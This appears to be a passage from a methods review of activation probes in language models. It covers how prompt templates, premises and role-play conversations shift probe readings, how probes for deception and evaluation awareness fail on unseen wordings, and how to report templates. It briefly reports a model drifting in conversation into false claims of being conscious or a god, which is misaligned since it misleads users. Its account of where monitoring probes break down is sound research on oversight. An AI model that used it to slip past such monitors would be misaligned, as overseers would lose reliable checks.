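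Matsutani and colleagues also measured how much the planes of the refitted probes overlapped. The overlap was smallest between probes fitted on prompts without examples and those fitted on prompts with examples. Low overlap alone doesn't show that the representation changed, since a model may store the grid in several places and each fit may pick a different one. But this can't explain why the frozen probes failed, because they weren't refitted.

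Erasing the probe's plane from the activations lowered the probability of the correct answer more than erasing a random plane did, and this difference was larger with worked examples. The move therefore coincided with greater use of the grid. But the model has to build the grid from the prompt, and representations of facts it learned in training may not move in the same way.

### When a premise should move the score

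A probe's score should sometimes change with context. "The children are wet" becomes more likely to be true once the text has said that they are playing in water, and a truth probe should reflect that. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) measured whether probes respond to context correctly. In one dataset, the premises state that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in winter there. The hypothesis is that a proposed answer to a question about New York's shortest days is correct. The researchers could also call the premises incorrect, replace them with unrelated ones or random characters, or leave them out.

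The study trained some probes on hypotheses without premises and others on hypotheses with affirmed premises, then applied both kinds to all the other versions without retraining. The table gives the average probability that the most accurate logistic regression probes in Llama2-7b assigned to the hypothesis.

| Text before the hypothesis | Probe trained without premises | Probe trained with premises |
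|---|---|---|
| Supporting premises, called correct | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Supporting premises, called incorrect | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| No premises (all hypotheses) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Contradicting premises, called incorrect | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Contradicting premises, called correct | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The supported hypotheses are right answers to school science questions and the contradicted ones are wrong answers, so some of the difference between the top and bottom rows may come from what the model learned in training. Comparing the first two rows avoids this problem because they use the same hypotheses and differ only in the verdict on the premises. Even for the probe trained without premises, that verdict changed the average from 0.59 to 0.78, so the model's representation of the hypothesis had changed in the right direction.

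The same probe also responded to text that should have made no difference. Schouten and colleagues divided the size of the score change after an irrelevant premise by the size of the change after the relevant one. The average ratio was 1.04 for random characters and 0.90 for unrelated premises, so irrelevant text changed the score about as much as the relevant premise did. Training with premises lowered the ratios to 0.52 and 0.58, which are still high.

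How far a relevant premise should move the score is harder to determine. Suppose a hypothesis has a 90% chance of being true if its premise is true and a 20% chance if the premise is false, and the model has learned in training that the premise is 95% likely. If the model treats the text as true, the score should be 0.9 when the text affirms the premise and 0.2 when the text denies it. If the model relies on what it learned in training, the score should be 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.865 in both cases. Schouten and colleagues score probes against both standards and point out that no probe can fully meet both. In its later layers, the instruction-tuned version of OLMo-7B came closer than the base version to treating the text as true.

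One experiment tested whether the reading of a premise affects the reading of the hypothesis by shifting the premise's activations in Llama2-13b along a probe direction, away from true. With the text unchanged, the probability of supported hypotheses fell, by about ten percentage points at most, and that of contradicted hypotheses rose. The effect is modest for a shift as large as the distance between the averages for true and false statements, but it shows that these directions carry some of the information the model uses to connect the two sentences.

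Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured the effect of context without training a probe. They told a model either to support or to refute a statement, then subtracted the activation for the false response from the activation for the true one. They did this with and without context and computed the angle between the two resulting vectors. In four models, the angle was near 90 degrees in the early layers and smaller in the middle layers, and on some datasets it grew again in later layers. Context that contradicted what the model had learned in training produced larger angles than context that agreed with it.

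However, this angle does not depend on whether the statement is true. For a false statement, both difference vectors reverse, which leaves the angle between them unchanged, so shuffling the truth labels would give the same angles. The angles measure how context changes the contrast between supporting and refuting a statement, which may or may not be how the model represents truth.

### Role-play conversations

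Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, applied a frozen probe throughout conversations, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, to distinguish factual answers from non-factual ones. They paired each yes-or-no question, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, with both answers in turn and read the activation at the word "Yes" or "No".

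Their first probe was trained on questions with no earlier text. Its output reversed after a short exchange in which the user declared it "opposite day" and the model gave two wrong answers. They suspected that the probe had learned which answer the model was expected to give, so they added opposite-day questions to the training data. In these questions the correct answer differs from the expected one, much as in Jayabahu's rival trials.

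Lampinen and colleagues then replayed two conversations that another model or writer had produced. In one, the model comes to claim that it is conscious. In the other, it praises the power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. They measure the probe's output with a margin, the factual answer's score minus the non-factual answer's. A shift that affects both answers equally cancels out, so a negative margin means that the difference between fact and falsehood has reversed along the probe direction. Even with the improved probe, the margin turned negative for questions on the conversation's topic, while it stayed roughly stable for general facts. The table shows how accurate the model's own answers were.

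| Questions | No earlier text | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| What the model is | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

General facts stayed stable partly because Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer by how well the probe classified general questions, and they included the test conversations when choosing. But the pattern was much the same in every layer where factuality was readable, so the choice of layer can't explain why only the conversation's own topic inverted.

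Several controls suggest that the inversion depends on the role the model is playing. The inversion was similar when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself. In a scripted argument between two models over whether they were conscious, the reading alternated with the speaker. Science fiction on related topics, presented as written by the model at the user's request, had much less effect. A final exchange in which the model criticized its own claims about chakras undid part of the inversion. The 12B version of Gemma showed similar but weaker changes, and the 4B version showed hardly any.

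Lampinen and colleagues interpret the changes as role-play and doubt that the model's underlying knowledge has changed. The argument between two models supports this, because stored knowledge is unlikely to reverse with each message. The probe seems to track what the current speaker would assert, much as Farquhar and colleagues' probes could track Alice's opinion. Opposite-day training makes a probe less sensitive to one way of reversing answers, but playing a character with mistaken convictions is a different way.

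Whether the inversion is a fault depends on what the probe is for. A character's enthusiasm for chakras, unlike a premise about winter in New York, is not evidence about the world, so a detector of false claims should give the same reading before and after. This probe would fail to flag the claims just when the model had started to make them. A probe meant to predict what the model will say next, however, should change its reading. The consciousness questions are less clear, because people disagree about which answers are factual.

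The study doesn't report probes refitted on the topic questions after the conversations, so facts about chakras may still have been readable along another direction. It also can't show that the model used the inverted direction to choose its answers, because the probe reads a token that is already part of the answer. In a separate test, the researchers pushed the activations before the answer along a direction that normally makes Gemma say yes. After the chakra conversation, this push made it say no to questions about chakras, but after the consciousness conversation, it still made it say yes to questions about consciousness.

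## How to choose, vary and report templates

A researcher who repeats a probing experiment from its description still has to make many small decisions. Published descriptions of evaluation-awareness probes don't state which layers count towards the score, whether start tokens and blank tokens enter the average activation, whether the program truncates long prompts, or how the prompt file encodes line breaks. Noël wrote 12 versions of the pipeline that all fit one description, and the choice among them accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the scores, more than any other single source. He wrote all 12 himself, so this share depends on what he chose to vary.

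Whether Qwen2.5-0.5B shows any signal depends on an unrecorded choice between the two renderings in Manek's notebook. Directions without any content average 0.148 under one rendering and 0.206 under the other, so the published score of 0.211 is about two standard deviations above average in the first case and only 0.2 standard deviations above it in the second.

Even invisible characters can change results. Noël's prompts passed through a spreadsheet file that kept Windows-style line endings, which changed the tokens and reversed the sign of one of his main results. His code now checks that the prompts match byte for byte across conditions before scoring.

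### What to record

Good records make results easier to reproduce. After Noël worked out three unstated conventions in Manek's pipeline, his scores for three of four models came within 0.002 of the published ones.

The safest way to report templates is to list the token IDs that the model received for one complete prompt under each template, along with the exact versions of the model and tokenizer. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) partly does this by printing the tokens that end the prompt in three model families. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports even a small difference in the separator. Its control experiment put a line break between question and answer, where the main runs used a space, and also dropped an instruction. The paper acknowledges that no run separated the effects of these two changes.

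| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Full token sequence | Printed text hides spaces, line breaks and special tokens |
| Start token | OLMo-2-32B doesn't add one, but its smaller siblings do |
| System slot | Some models have no system role, and some templates insert text of their own |
| Assistant marker | It may be present or absent, and its tokens differ between models |
| Whitespace and newlines | They can change the tokens around them |
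| Truncation | Cutting a long prompt can remove the question or the answer cue |
| Read position | The same offset can fall on different kinds of token |

As Jayabahu recommends, researchers should describe the read position in terms of the template, as in "last token of the assistant header". If the probe averages over tokens, they should also state which ones.

Gemma 2 has no system role, so Noël put the instruction in the user's turn. Comparing Gemma 2 with models that received the instruction in a system turn confounds differences between the models with differences in where the instruction appears. Researchers can avoid this by putting the instruction in the user's turn for every model.

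### Assigning templates to items

The template should not predict the label. If 80% of the prompts are positive under one template and 20% under another, a probe can score well by detecting the template. Each template should have the same ratio of positive to negative items, as when Devbunova trained on all four combinations of purpose and format.

The simplest way to do this is to run every item under every template. This also makes comparisons between templates more precise. Suppose a probe correctly labels 85% of 200 statements under each of two templates. If each template has its own set of statements, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points. If both templates use the same statements, and the probe's errors under the two templates have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error is 1.6 points.

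The alternative is to give each item one template at random, separately for positive and negative items. With a budget of 1,600 prompts and eight templates, this allows 1,600 different statements instead of 200. Random assignment is therefore attractive for training, where varied content helps, but running every item under every template is better for testing.

When an item appears under several templates, all its versions must stay on the same side of the train-test split. Otherwise the probe can score well on a test item because it was trained on another version of it. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), a study of video-language models, keeps all four versions of an item together and chooses the layer using only training data. In one of Jayabahu's experiments, a probe for deceptive instructions scored between 0.989 and 1.000 when training and test prompts came from the same games, and between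 0.66 and 0.95 when both the games and the wordings were new. New wording may explain some of that drop, but the first set of scores is clearly weak evidence of how the probe performs on new prompts.

With instruction pairs, the template defines the label, so balancing is impossible and the researcher has to rely on trials where the model disobeys. If the model obeys on a share p of trials, getting n trials where it disobeys takes about n/(1 − p) trials in total. Jayabahu calculates that getting 25 takes 100 trials when the model obeys 75% of the time, 500 at 95% and 2,500 at 99%.

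### Testing on a template left out of training

A probe trained on several templates is less likely to rely on the wording of any one of them. To check whether it still does, the researcher trains it on all but one template, tests it on new items under the omitted template, and repeats this for each template.

Jayabahu did this with five ways of telling Gemma-2-9B to be honest or deceptive. The table gives the AUROC for detecting the deceptive instruction, with the mean added in the last row.

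| Wording left out | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Second | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Third | 0.969 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Fourth | 1.000 | 0.825 | 1.000 | 0.942 |
| Fifth | 0.404 | 0.501 | 0.991 | 0.867 |
| Mean | 0.87 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The first four wordings contain opposites such as "truth" and "falsehood". Jayabahu wrote the fifth without any such words, so only the values it prescribes distinguish honesty from deception. At layer 8, the probe seems to have learned to detect these opposites. When Jayabahu trained a separate probe on each wording, the probes for the first four had a mean AUROC of 0.948 on each other's wordings and 0.497 on the fifth.

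Without the fifth wording, layer 8 would have looked almost perfect. A left-out template is therefore a serious test only if it differs in kind from the training templates. If five of eight templates are paraphrases of the same question, the researcher should leave out all five together.

Training probes on more templates will probably help, although the best evidence comes from training language models. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) trained models on 5 or 10 prompt formats and tested them on 5 others. With one small exception, models trained on more formats scored better on the new formats, and their scores varied less between them.

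Researchers should compute the AUROC separately for each left-out template before averaging. *Latent Undertow* (2026) left out whole datasets, and the AUROC of the best type of probe fell from 0.998 on familiar datasets to an average of 0.918 on new ones. A small neural network averaged 0.844 within each left-out dataset, but only 0.747 when the researchers pooled all its scores into one ranking. Each left-out dataset had its own newly trained probe, and the scores of different probes weren't on a common scale.

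### Frozen, refitted and centred probes

Researchers should report scores for both frozen and refitted probes, because both are needed to tell whether the detector failed or the information was lost. They should also report which template the frozen probe was trained on, since transfer can work better in one direction than the other. At layer 16, Jayabahu's probe trained on the fifth wording had a mean AUROC of 0.81 on the other four, while probes trained on those four averaged 0.60 on the fifth. With eight templates, a researcher can train a probe on each, test it on all eight, and publish all 64 scores.

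Centring activations by template can correct a probe's threshold, but only if the template shifts all activations in the same way. Jayabahu ran the same games under different system prompts and found that the shift was almost uniform in Llama's early layers and less so in later ones. Centring can't remove the part of the shift that varies from game to game, which the reported distances suggest was about a tenth of the squared shift at layer 4 and about a third at layer 32.

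A deployed monitor also needs a stored mean from balanced data for each template. If the developer can't supply one, the relevant accuracy is the one without centring, so a paper should report accuracy both with and without it.

### Controls and what they rule out

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) pairs each of its controls with the alternative explanation it addresses. The same can be done for templates.

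| Control | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Text-only baseline | The probe scores no better than a classifier given the words |
| Labels shuffled within each template | The score comes from recognizing templates or from a faulty split |
| Neutral prefix of the same length | Any added text would have the same effect |

The text-only baseline should receive the whole prompt, including the template, and be tested on the same held-out templates as the probe. Garg recommends choosing the baseline before seeing the probe's scores, and reporting how much of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score the probe closes. On Gurnee and Tegmark's place names, a baseline that counted short letter sequences reached an R² of 0.61 for places around the world. The probe reached 0.91, closing 77% of the gap. For places in New York City, the probe barely improved on the baseline, reaching 0.36 compared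 with 0.33.

Shuffling labels within each template keeps the template's share of positive labels but breaks the link between label and item. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can beat chance only by using differences between templates or leaks between training and test data. If the templates are balanced and the split has no leaks, this probe should score about 0.5. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) similarly shuffles labels only among hidden states at the same position in a chain of reasoning.

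Comparing a prompt with the neutral prefix shows whether the prompt's meaning matters. *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?* (2025) found that almost any prompt, including a random one, generally improved probes on the older model BERT for film reviews and toxic comments. A researcher who had tried only the relevant prompt could have attributed the whole gain to its meaning. The relevant prompt beat the random one in BERT on some tasks, but not on topic classification, and the study found no consistent pattern across models and datasets.

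A paraphrase test gives a baseline for judging how much a probe's score changes. *CG-Probes* (2026), a study of patients' queries, compares the effect of changing a query's grade with the effect of changing only its wording. Changing the grade moved the probe's score 3.7 times as far as rewording did for one type of grade and 6.2 times as far for another.

### Templates as a sample

Psycholinguists faced a similar problem with words. Suppose that in an experiment, 50 people read 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs. Testing 500 people would give a more precise estimate for those 40 words, but the difference might disappear with other nouns and verbs. In 1973, Herbert Clark called ignoring this possibility the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Noël argues that using a single prompt wording is the same mistake.

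If the researcher treats the templates as a sample, the standard error of the mean score is roughly the standard deviation across templates divided by the square root of their number. The usual confidence interval comes from resampling the test items, so it leaves out variation between templates and variation from retraining the probe. In one of Jayabahu's runs, a probe had an AUROC of 0.965 with an interval of 0.948 to 0.978. Two larger runs gave 0.849 and 0.897, both far below that interval.

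A mean reported without the spread can also suggest a score that no wording produced. In Jayabahu's test, the mean of 0.87 at layer 8 combines four nearly perfect scores with one below chance. Anyone planning to use that probe needs to know about the failure, so Jayabahu warns against averaging the five wordings as if they were interchangeable.

Templates that a researcher writes aren't a random sample, so the standard error covers only templates written in a similar way. The paper should explain where its templates came from. Collecting templates from several published studies, or asking several people to write them independently, would make the sample more representative.

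### What recent studies report

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 already vary the wording, for different reasons. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compares its probes with models that are asked whether a conversation is high-stakes, using the best of four prompt templates for each model. This makes the comparison harder for the probes, but it doesn't show how new wording affects either method. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested models' answers to the same 500 questions under five prompt variants.

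| Study | What varies | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Poulis and colleagues | Five templates, plus control wordings | AUROC by layer, cosines between templates and frozen-probe losses |
| Noël | 36 framing pairs | The trend with model size for every pair |
| Jayabahu | Five instruction wordings | AUROC for every left-out wording |
| Fang and colleagues | Three answer cues | Mean cosine and search accuracy for each cue |
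| *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?* | Relevant, unrelated and random prompts | Probe performance against the plain input and a random prompt |
| *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* | Four templates for asking the model | The best template's score on new data |
| Karmakar and Chatterjee | Five prompt variants | Accuracy and the gap between best and worst |

Of these, only Jayabahu trained probes on several wordings and tested them on a new one. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares its probes with prompt length, special tokens and random directions. These comparisons help check for a format confound, but they don't replace testing other templates.

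The gap between the best and worst templates is easy to understand. On film-review sentiment, it was 8 percentage points for Phi-4-mini and 50 for Mistral-7B. However, the gap tends to grow as a study adds templates. For scores that follow a bell curve, the expected gap is about 2.1 standard deviations with four templates and 2.8 with eight. The standard deviation is therefore better for comparing studies.

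Karmakar and Chatterjee also show that a template can cause errors in the measurement rather than in the model's answers. When they asked for step-by-step reasoning on science questions, average accuracy fell from 80% to 14% because their scoring program read the first character of the response. Scoring the same reasoning in two other ways gave 76% and 81%. A probe has the same weakness if a new template puts a different kind of token at its read position, so the researcher should check that position before concluding that the probe is at fault.

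### A worked study

The following study and all its numbers are invented. A researcher wants to know whether a truth probe works under wording it hasn't seen. She collects 600 statements, half of them true, and keeps 200 for testing, also half true. She puts every statement into eight templates, for 4,800 prompts, and records the activations at the last token of the assistant header. She chooses the layer using only the training statements and the templates in each training set.

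| Template | Refitted probe | Probe frozen from A | Template left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Statement alone | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| B. "Consider this statement." | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| C. "Statement:" | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| D. "Is the following correct?" | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| E. "True or false?" | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| F. "Does this match the facts?" | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| G. Fact-checker system prompt | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
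| H. Two worked examples first | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

Truth is readable under every template, since the refitted probes all score at least 0.93. The probe trained on A and not refitted scores lower on templates with a question and much lower on those with worked examples, so its direction no longer separates the classes well. Training on seven templates recovers most of the loss on the question templates, perhaps because the training set always includes two other question templates. Leaving out D, E and F together would test that.

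The left-out scores have a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.07. Dividing the standard deviation by √8 gives a standard error of 0.025. The 95% interval, widened because there are only eight templates, runs from 0.84 to 0.96. This interval is rough because any two of the eight probes share six training templates. If she had left out only template C, she would have reported 0.94, with an interval of about 0.91 to 0.97 from the 200 test statements, and the score for H is far below that interval.

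Her text-only baseline scores 0.52, and probes trained on labels shuffled within each template score 0.50. To find out why the score drops on H, she replaces its two examples with neutral sentences of the same length and tests the probe trained on A to G. The probe scores 0.89, so the length of the added text doesn't explain the drop. She could next keep the examples but remove their "True" and "False" labels.

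Her paper gives the full table, the token sequences and this sentence: "Probes trained on seven templates and tested on new statements under the eighth had a mean AUROC of 0.90 (SD across templates 0.07; range 0.73 to 0.94, lowest with worked examples), compared with 0.93 to 0.96 for probes refitted to each template and 0.52 for a text-only baseline."

### When one template is enough

If a product always uses one template, its developer should train and test the probe, and set its threshold, on exactly that template. For a product that always uses template H, the average over all eight templates is of little use. A probe trained on H scores 0.93 on H, while one trained on the other seven scores 0.73. The read position can also be chosen to suit the model. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* selects it by cross-validation from the last few tokens of the chat template.

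The content inside the fixed format still varies. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) compares two prompts for having a language model write a monitor's training conversations. One describes only the concept to detect, and the other also lists the kinds of conversation the monitor will see. A developer who knows the product can supply such a list, and should include long conversations and tool results if users will produce them.

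A claim about a fixed format also applies only while that format is in use. A new system prompt, a tokenizer update or a change in how the software adds the assistant marker alters the rendered prompt. Before switching to the new format, the developer can run a stored set of labelled prompts through both formats, compare the token sequences, and test the old probe and its threshold on the new activations.
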